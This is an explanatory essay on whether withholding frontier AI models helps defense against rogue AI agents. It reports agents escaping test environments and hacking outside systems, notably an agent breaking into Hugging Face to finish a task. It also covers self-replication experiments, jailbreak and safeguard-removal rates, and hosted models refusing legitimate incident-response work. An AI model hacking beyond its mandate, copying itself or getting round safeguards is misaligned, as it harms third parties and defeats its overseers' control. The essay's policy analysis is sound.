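# Whether withholding the strongest AI models helps or hurts defense against rogue AI agents

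## What rogue agents, open weights and withholding are

AI companies decide who may use each model they build, and on what terms. These decisions affect security because a model that helps people find and repair software flaws can also help an intruder exploit them, and the intruder may be an AI agent that has escaped human control. Some people want developers to keep their strongest models from open release, so that defenders always have a better model than the one such an agent runs on. Others reply that open release equips many more defenders, researchers and small providers, and that withholding models mostly deprives these groups of tools for defense. Part of this disagreement is about words, since people on both sides use "rogue", "open" and "withheld" to mean several different things.

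### Rogue agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. One example is a coding assistant that edits files and runs programs by itself. A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the limits its developer or operator set.

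That definition covers two situations that call for quite different responses. An agent may overstep during a task by taking an unauthorized action to finish it. It is still running where its operator put it, and the operator can stop it. Or an agent may persist, running on machines that nobody has authorized it to use and perhaps copying itself to others, in which case no single operator can stop it.

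In 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said it had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said it was rogue in the sense that its behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was plainly an unacceptable way to finish the task, which makes it hard to maintain that the agent simply did as OpenAI asked. Hobbhahn's usage is more practical for questions of defense, since a company with an intruder on its servers has much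 the same work to do whatever the intruder's motives.

Persistence requires more of an agent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a set of tests called RepliBench that breaks self-copying into component abilities, such as obtaining the agent's own model file, installing it on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power. Palisade Research, an American group, has since reported an experiment in which AI models broke into computers, copied themselves and used the copies to attack further machines, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). The evaluation organization METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set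 of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Neither Palisade's experiment nor METR's judgment shows that an agent could survive for months while people try to remove it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for a still more serious situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.

Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI running wild by itself. An agent that follows a criminal's instructions is a case of misuse, and remedies aimed at the criminal, such as arrest, don't work against an agent that nobody is directing. But both kinds of agent would exploit the same security flaws.

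### Weights, open-weight models and hosted models

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its tasks well. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes weights as the values that determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output, such as an answer. The weights are stored in a file, which in 2023 was usually smaller than 256 gigabytes, so people can easily copy and share them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

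An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data or training code. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can publish the information, or keep it private and let people use the tool. Hosting the model lets the developer monitor how people use it, refuse particular requests, ban users who break the rules, and remove an ability that turns out to be harmful.

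Publishing a model's weights ends most of that control. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring. When a user runs the model on their own hardware, known as self-hosting, the monitoring stops and the user can remove the filters. The user can remove the refusal training nearly as easily by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. The developer also cannot recall the weights. Seger and colleagues observe that open release has no "undo" function, and that a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone switch to it.

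Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. They add that one capable group can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which people with far less skill can then download.

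### The range of release choices

Developers have more options than "open" or "closed". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject that binary, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lays out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open. She also treats who gets access as a separate question from the technical form of access. A developer can offer either a hosted model or a download to approved users only, or to the public. Five choices matter most for the argument about defenders.

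| Release choice | Who can use the model | What control the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and agents | Full control | The unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in the Hugging Face incident |
| Vetted partners | Organizations the developer has selected | Monitoring, refusal, cutting off access | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in its first weeks |
| General hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Monitoring, refusal, cutting off access | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
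| Delayed release of weights | Selected or hosted users first, later anyone | As for a hosted model until publication, very little afterwards | GLM-5.3 over its whole release |
| Immediate release of weights | Anyone, from the first day | Very little | DeepSeek's R1 |

GLM-5.3 appears twice because a model can move down the table as its developer widens access. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cybersecurity ability had grown faster than expected during the later stages of training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and that only selected security partners would have the model during that time. Z.ai then widened hosted access and later released the weights.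 According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and this requirement has no end date.

Moving a model down the table is easy, but moving it back up is close to impossible. A model can also move down without its developer intending it. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by offering hosted access first, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and Seger and colleagues report that they were on the public internet within about a week. Restricting a download to trusted people offers much weaker protection than restricting a hosted model, because each recipient can pass the file on.

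### The two senses of withholding

A developer withholds a model in the narrower sense when it keeps the weights private but lets anyone use the model on its servers. It withholds a model in the stricter sense when it keeps the weights private and limits use to its own staff or selected parties. Anthropic withheld Claude 4 only in the narrower sense.

An argument for the narrower policy may not support the stricter one. Irreversibility is a serious reason to hesitate before publishing weights, but it gives a developer no reason to keep a small hosting company away from a hosted model, because the developer can later close that company's account. The worry that an agent could run a downloaded model where no provider can see it or cut it off is also no reason to withhold a hosted model. Supporters of the stricter policy have to show that the controls on hosted models fail as well. There is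 some evidence that they do. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model through its developer's own service can override its guardrails, and Solaiman warns that a system can be vulnerable to attackers who can only send it queries. The two sides should therefore be arguing about how often such failures happen and how much harm gets through before the developer notices.

Some defenders object to withholding because they want to inspect a model, adapt it, or run it where their confidential data is kept, and general hosted access doesn't let them do any of this. Others only want to use the best model available. Hosted access should be enough for them if the model will do the work, but sometimes it won't. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems, guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping, and the company turned to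 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. For that investigation, Hugging Face was in roughly the same position as a company with no access to the frontier models.

Most research on the dangers of open weights is about people misusing them, and its conclusions do not necessarily apply to agents acting on their own. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote that framework and has an interest in the answer. Still, the burden seems to be on those who disagree to explain how open weights would help a rogue agent.

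### What defense consists of

Defenders have four main jobs, and different people do each of them.

The first is fixing flaws in software before an intruder uses them. Security specialists call a flaw that an intruder could exploit a vulnerability, and one that the software's provider does not yet know about a zero-day. Once a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it, and then every organization running the software has to install it. Commercial vendors write, check and publish fixes for their own products. For much open-source software, volunteer maintainers do this, sometimes only one or two people for code that thousands of companies depend on. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity and some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the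 world's servers. It has offered to scan maintainers' code for them, which would give them more flaws to fix but no more time to fix them.

Whoever runs the machines is responsible for detecting intrusions and reconstructing them. Reconstruction means working out from the logs where the intruder went, what it took and which passwords to replace. Large companies employ security teams for this work or hire outside specialists. At a small hosting company, which rents server space to other businesses, the person who reads the logs may also answer customers' calls. The logs are full of confidential material, which is one reason defenders like to run a model on their own hardware.

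A persistent agent also needs computing power, which defenders can try to deny it. Cloud companies check customers' identities and look for fraudulent payments. Bengio and colleagues include passing such identity checks among the abilities that matter for self-copying. Hardware owners watch for machines running work nobody ordered. AI developers help by guarding the weights of their closed models against theft, but they can't protect open weights this way because those are already public.

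Finally, somebody has to shut down the copies. If an agent depends on a hosted model, the model's developer can stop every copy at once by closing the accounts they use. If the copies are self-hosting, hosting companies, network operators and the owners of infected machines have to find each one. The researchers warned, according to Euronews, that switching off a single computer would not be enough once working copies exist elsewhere.

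A better AI model helps a great deal with finding flaws and reading logs, but switching off a rented server takes no AI, only the authority to do it and knowledge of which server it is.

### A defender and an agent searching the same program

Suppose a widely used file-transfer program contains ten serious flaws that nobody knows about. A defender searches it with an AI model, and the maintainers repair whatever the defender finds. A rogue agent then searches the repaired program, and needs just one remaining flaw to get in. (All the numbers here are invented.)

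In the first case, the defender and the agent have equal models, each with a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The agent can use a flaw only if the defender missed it and the agent finds it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that the agent can use none of the ten flaws is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. So the agent gets in about 94% of the time, even though the defender went first and removed half the flaws on average.

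If the defender gets a stronger model that finds each flaw with a 90% chance, and the agent's model stays the same, the chance that the defender misses a given flaw and the agent finds it falls to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The agent then gets in about 40% of the time. If the defender's model finds 99% of flaws, the agent gets in about 5% of the time. Because the agent needs only one missed flaw, the defender has to find nearly all of them, and the last few matter far more than the first few. This is the basic reason to care about a capability lead, which is how much better the defenders' models are than the rogue agent's.

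The results depend heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that the defender and the agent find flaws independently. Two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, and if they found exactly the same ones, a defender who searched first would leave the agent none to use. A defender with an equal model and a head start therefore has a better chance than the 94% suggests. The second assumption is that the repairs reach the machines. A small hosting company that never installs them is still running the program with all ten flaws, and the agent succeeds against that company 99.9% of the time, however good the defender's model was.

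## The case for withholding the strongest models

In the file-transfer example, the defender did well only with a much better model than the agent had. Supporters of withholding think that AI developers can bring this situation about, because developers decide which weights become public. Different supporters stress different parts of the argument, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. A rogue agent outside a laboratory needs weights that it can obtain, since it can't run for long on a model whose developer wants to shut it off.
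2. The best weights it can obtain are open weights, and these are weaker than the best closed models.
3. Stronger models do better than weaker ones at the defensive work that matters.
4. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards. Each release of a stronger open-weight model therefore permanently raises what every later rogue agent can run.
5. Developers can watch how people use a hosted model and cut off anyone who misuses it.

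The conclusion is that developers should keep their strongest models hosted, so that defenders can use them and rogue agents can't.

The argument counts only against releasing a model that would be the best open-weight model at the time. If a developer publishes a model weaker than one already available for download, a rogue agent gains very little. Someone who accepts all five premises can therefore welcome the open release of weaker models.

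### Who makes the argument, and what they want withheld

Most of the premises appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British institute that built the RepliBench tests. AISI writes that open release of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders who have the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. But AISI doesn't recommend withholding. It lists benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and a stable model that no provider can change, and describes the problem as balancing these benefits against security.

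Anthropic acted on this conclusion in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors more caution about open models than Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and wants the United States to develop more of them.

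Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models would be too risky to publish "at least initially". They recommended staged release and supervised access for researchers and auditors. Their threshold depends on what a model can do, and they point out that a model can fall behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Anthropic has since reported on its *Frontier Red Team* page that the open-weight models it tested on surveillance and weapons tasks were behind the best closed ones but often still worryingly capable.

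*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. States would keep advanced AI chips, model weights and dangerous uses of AI away from "rogue actors", a term that mostly refers to terrorists and other hostile groups. Countries would agree not to openly release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skills of an expert virologist.

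Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now leads the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed the most secrecy. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he called for a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to build AI systems that could defend people against rogue AIs. The laboratories would share their defensive methods with each other but not with the public, and would keep any advances in AI capability secret. He reasoned that whoever builds a rogue AI will probably start from the latest published research, so the defenders' systems can stay ahead only if some of the research behind them is unpublished. His proposal goes well beyond keeping weights private, since a company could follow Anthropic's policy and still publish papers that help others build an equivalent model.

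These people don't all have the same danger in mind. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, it doesn't help much that somebody else has a better model, so Hendrycks and colleagues care mainly about whether a model crosses a threshold. Bengio's proposal and AISI's preparation time are about how strong a model is relative to what defenders have. On this view, a model could become safer to publish once defenders have something better and have used it. The rest of this section is mostly about relative strength, since the argument about rogue agents depends on it.

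### What a rogue agent could obtain

An agent that had to train its own model would need a lot of money. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the two chips that can run it cost about $4 an hour. Today's open-weight models are bigger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, compared with 70 billion for that Llama model. On the same assumptions, it would need at least eight such chips, at very roughly $16 an hour. Training a model costs so much more than running one that an agent's options depend mainly on whose weights it can get.

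Somebody could steal a closed model's weights, and an agent that starts inside a laboratory may already be close to them. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments and hacking outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Withholding a model does not weaken an agent that runs on it, so the claim that a rogue agent must rely on open weights depends on laboratories guarding their own weights well. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can protect weights against terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but consider protection against the most capable states implausible. They still think public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because anyone can get published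 weights.

Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones overall. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model most capable at cyber tasks when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Media Monitor* reports that in October the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, and that open models were a few months behind.

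The difference can disappear on particular tasks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputed the common claim that models trained on the outputs of American ones are always inferior, using GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example. Axios reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat leading closed models at finding known flaws but trailed two of them at developing exploits. Defenders most want a lead in finding flaws, so an overall ranking of models may exaggerate the lead they have.

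### Whether a stronger model makes a stronger defender

There is limited evidence that defenders need the strongest models. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that count doesn't show how many a weaker model would have found in the same code. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of them without models like Mythos, and the security firm Aisle said that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim, but if it is right, some of the ability that people credit to a model comes from the software around it, and a defender with good software can make do with a weaker model.

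Defenders can also run a cheaper model more times on the same budget. AISI found that one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs of the DeepSeek model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a cheap model has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it searches. If the searches were independent, ten of them would have an 89% chance of finding the flaw. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again for the same reason, and no number of searches will find a flaw that is beyond the model's ability.

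Some tasks seem to be beyond weaker models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes a test in which Anthropic asked models to take full control of open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 succeeded on a small share of the tasks. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that models had crossed a threshold. A defender can use this ability to prove that a flaw is serious and needs fixing quickly, but it is at least as useful to an intruder.

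A better test would give a strong model and a weak one the same code and budget, then count the flaws that only the strong one finds. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to believe that stronger models help defenders find flaws, but the size of the benefit is much less clear. Supporters can take some confidence from the file-transfer arithmetic, because the last few flaws matter most and a weak model is most likely to miss those.

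### What publication makes permanent

Supporters' strongest argument is that safeguards on open-weight models don't last. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, even though Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening its controls. Removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but usually complied when asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Researchers are trying to build open-weight models that resist tampering, but a recent preprint mentioned in *Media Monitor* found that no current method withstands every attack.

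Open weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to generate strings of text that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers didn't have. Developers have had three years to respond to that particular attack.

A published model stays available, and its safeguards stay easy to remove, but its release doesn't necessarily do permanent damage, as supporters of withholding sometimes too quickly conclude. If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later, the first release gave rogue agents a model of that strength only four months sooner. The danger from a given model also falls as people fix the flaws it can find. Seger and colleagues accept this, and say that a model too risky to publish today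 may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient.

The best-known argument that open AI models favor attackers is also largely about flaws in the AI models themselves, whereas a rogue agent breaking into a company would mostly exploit flaws in ordinary software. Seger and colleagues take the argument from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask several questions about any publication that could help both attackers and defenders. They ask whether either side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many more people will work on defenses as a result, and whether good fixes exist and are easy to get to everyone who needs them. For ordinary software, Seger and colleagues say, the answers often favor openness, since patches are fairly easy to write and automatic updates deliver them. They tentatively conclude that capable AI models are different, but many of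 their reasons concern flaws in the models that developers don't fully understand and can't neatly fix, and those reasons don't apply to ordinary software.

The supporters' best answer is that ordinary software often goes unpatched. Seger and colleagues note that people who build on open-source software more often than not fail to apply updates. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web's article that a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. If intruders adapt faster than defenders, giving both the same model at once helps the intruders first.

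By October 6, 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but not much, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an intruder used, particularly if the intruder self-hosted it.

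### Watching and cutting off hosted use

Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. Its controls seem to have some effect. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on it. In Anthropic's tests of its own models, reported by Fasano and colleagues, the techniques that beat GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

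Other closed models have done worse. Some prompts, called universal jailbreaks, get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. When the nonprofit Far.ai looked for them in Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, it found hundreds. The Next Web notes that the developer of a closed model can repair it after such a discovery. This is an advantage over open weights, but only if the developer finds out in time. An intruder who keeps a jailbreak secret can keep using it until somebody notices.

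Anthropic didn't trust these controls to contain its strongest model. In a June 2026 update on Project Glasswing, it wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which as far as it knew no AI developer had yet built. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) quotes the statement and reports that Anthropic offered the public a more restricted version the following week. Supporters cite this admission as their reason for withholding in the stricter sense.

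This reason counts against the premise that hosted use is easy to control. A supporter can't say both that hosting keeps a model out of dangerous hands and that its controls are too weak for the models that matter most. The sensible position is that hosting offers better control than publication, though imperfect, and that the case for limiting hosted use gets weaker as safeguards improve. Stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders, since a model that refuses a safety nonprofit's benchmark will probably refuse some legitimate defensive work too, as Hugging Face discovered.

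### A lead that few defenders may use

Critics object that a better model does little for defenders who can't use it. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai has argued that defensive tools should reach small teams and open-source developers, not only a few partners of closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues partly agree, saying that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit people securing their systems.

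Supporters can reply that a few defenders can protect many people. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a browser and the developer fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never used an AI model. A few programs run on a very large number of machines, so it makes sense to give the best model first to the people who maintain those programs. Supporters add that the restriction is temporary. Anthropic said in the same June update that it was working as quickly as it could toward general access.

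This reply works well for popular software with active maintainers. It doesn't help a small hosting company whose weak point is a badly configured server or a program an employee wrote ten years ago. No Glasswing partner will ever look at these, so the company's own staff would need access to a capable model to check them. They would also need it to read logs after an intrusion, which somebody has to do separately for every victim.

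### The interests of the companies that recommend it

The other objection is that closed laboratories profit from the policy they recommend. They sell access to hosted models, and AISI's prices show how far open-weight rivals can undercut them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about cyber-capable open weights three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's stated concern about open weights used to focus on the theft of intellectual property, but the company now names safety as its main concern. Critics can reasonably find the change convenient, though it also came as open-weight models were becoming much better at hacking.

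A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and several supporters of restriction don't sell models. AISI and CAISI are government bodies, and both have tested Chinese open-weight models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic's report appeared. Opponents of restriction have financial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Z.ai builds its business on open weights. Claims tested only by an interested company, such as Anthropic's finding that its safeguards held, deserve the most caution.

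Bengio shares much of the critics' worry. His 2023 essay warns that restrictions on open release could give dangerous power to the few laboratories allowed to work on the strongest systems, and in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) he treats concentrated power as a catastrophic risk alongside rogue AIs and destruction by weak actors. He therefore wanted nonprofit laboratories in several countries to do the defensive work. He argued that a company has to please its investors and would be tempted to keep important discoveries from its competitors and to compromise on safety. Sharing among several laboratories also gives some protection if one produces a rogue AI, because the others would have systems at least as capable.

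The conflict of interest is mainly a reason to change who holds the strongest models and who decides when to release them. At present, a developer decides who gets access to its own models and when to release them. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and it also judges when its safeguards are good enough to give everyone else access.

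## The case for releasing strong models openly

Supporters of open release think defenders should be able to use a strong model without a developer's permission. They expect defenders to have the advantage if everyone can get the same model, because defenders are more numerous, own the systems under attack and have more computing power. They also expect that when a developer withholds a model, capable intruders will find a substitute but small defenders often won't be able to. And they value self-hosting because a model on a defender's own hardware can do security work without refusals and without sending secrets to a provider.

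The claim about numbers and computing power supports wide access of any kind, including hosted access. Only the claim about self-hosting is specifically a reason for developers to publish weights.

### Numbers, ownership and computing power

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security writer Joshua Saxe (2026) makes the fullest case that equal access favors defenders. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and control the software, which they can check with AI before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organization by traditional methods, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

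Outnumbering attackers helps defenders only if they share what they find. Suppose 1,000 companies can each use 10 hours of GPU time a month to check their systems, and one intruder has 500 hours. Together the companies have 20 times as much computing power as the intruder. This is an advantage if they all run the same program and pool their findings. But if each company runs its own software, it can't benefit from the others' checks, and the intruder can use all 500 hours against a company that has only 10.

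Saxe's point about skilled teams also leaves out attackers who are short of people. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled labor has long forced attackers to either focus on a few valuable targets or use generic tools against many. AI agents can tailor an attack to each of thousands of targets, and the attacker still profits even if most attempts fail. If that is right, AI increases the danger most for organizations that attackers used to think weren't worth a tailored attack.

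Defenders also own the systems, which is a more dependable advantage. A software company can search new code for flaws before an intruder sees it, and this head start matters most when both sides' models tend to find the same ones. Ownership helps much less with old code already in wide use, because both sides can start searching it on the same day.

### Substitutes and self-hosting

Saxe expects attackers to do without closed models, because open-weight models are only a few months behind and can be more useful to an attacker once retrained for hacking. If so, restricting closed models mostly affects people who follow the rules.

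If a developer withholds a model and an intruder can download a substitute, a small hosting company can download it too. The company is worse off than the intruder only if it lacks the hardware or skill to use the substitute, or if the intruder has options the company doesn't, such as stolen weights. The availability of substitutes is therefore a stronger argument against a legal ban on open-weight models than against a single developer's decision not to publish, because honest companies would obey a ban and criminals would ignore it.

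Hugging Face's response to the intrusion illustrates the case for self-hosting, because a hosted model refused to help. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune that a team in the middle of an incident needs a tool that will examine malicious code and a provider that won't flag its account (Emily Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). He said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

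A hosted model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the defender. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. A company that had built its defenses on either model would have had to replace it at short notice, whereas it could have kept running a model it had already downloaded.

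### From OpenAI's founding to Zuckerberg

The idea that many AI systems can keep each other in check is at least as old as OpenAI. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed over dinner in 2015 whether a few AI systems controlled by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many would be safer. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*). The founders were a little more careful in OpenAI's announcement, where they wrote that they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely" (reproduced in Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

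Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong threat. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. If Dr. Good publishes what she has learned, Dr. Amoral can use it immediately, so the most careless developer determines how fast AI advances. Alexander said his argument depended on assuming both that AI would go very quickly from modest to superhuman ability and that it would be hard to control. He agreed that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would stop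 anyone from gaining too much power.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in an email that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the email on his blog. OpenAI now offers mostly closed models.

Alexander has moved in the other direction, though only as far as neutrality. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he wrote that in 2015 he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. Instead, progress turned out to depend on enormous computing power. He wrote that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve upon it. That is a little too strong, since fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular task, but nobody can cheaply turn a downloaded model into the next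 frontier model.

He also expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would leave time to warn people and prepare. His tolerance of open weights therefore depends on someone keeping stronger models closed. He thinks criminals will probably use open-weight models for some expensive hacks, and governments will then panic and ban the models, but he thinks fighting for a ban before that would fail.

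Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg made a more practical version of the many-AIs argument in a 2024 essay supporting open models. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reports that Zuckerberg was more cautious a year later, citing the risks of superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be careful about what it publishes.

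### The 2026 open letter

Meta was nevertheless among the first 25 signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026. Others included Microsoft, Hugging Face, the French AI developer Mistral, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organized the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by August 2. Tom's Hardware notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

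Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one provider. On security, they say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said two days earlier in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that a world with one model would have one point of attack. This is a good argument for variety, but openness doesn't guarantee it. If most companies download the same popular model, they will share its weaknesses.

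The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They don't promise to publish their own strongest models. This is presumably why Google and OpenAI could join later, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, while continuing to sell mostly closed models. Huang wants "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to a post quoted in Fortune (2026). The letter is therefore evidence of wide opposition to a ban, but much weaker evidence on whether developers should publish their strongest models.

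Ben Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that frontier models should be open, and warns that keeping them behind paywalls could produce "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect or control the services they depend on.

### Saxe's two essays

Saxe is more useful than the letter on security because he says plainly what harm open release can do. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after Z.ai published that model in June 2026, he explains that attackers who used hosted models risked exposure. Even if they could keep fake accounts running and persuade a model to help, the provider logged everything, so investigators might later learn their methods and targets. He thinks this risk had helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 removed it. He expected an underground market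 in uncensored versions of open-weight models, similar to the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords.

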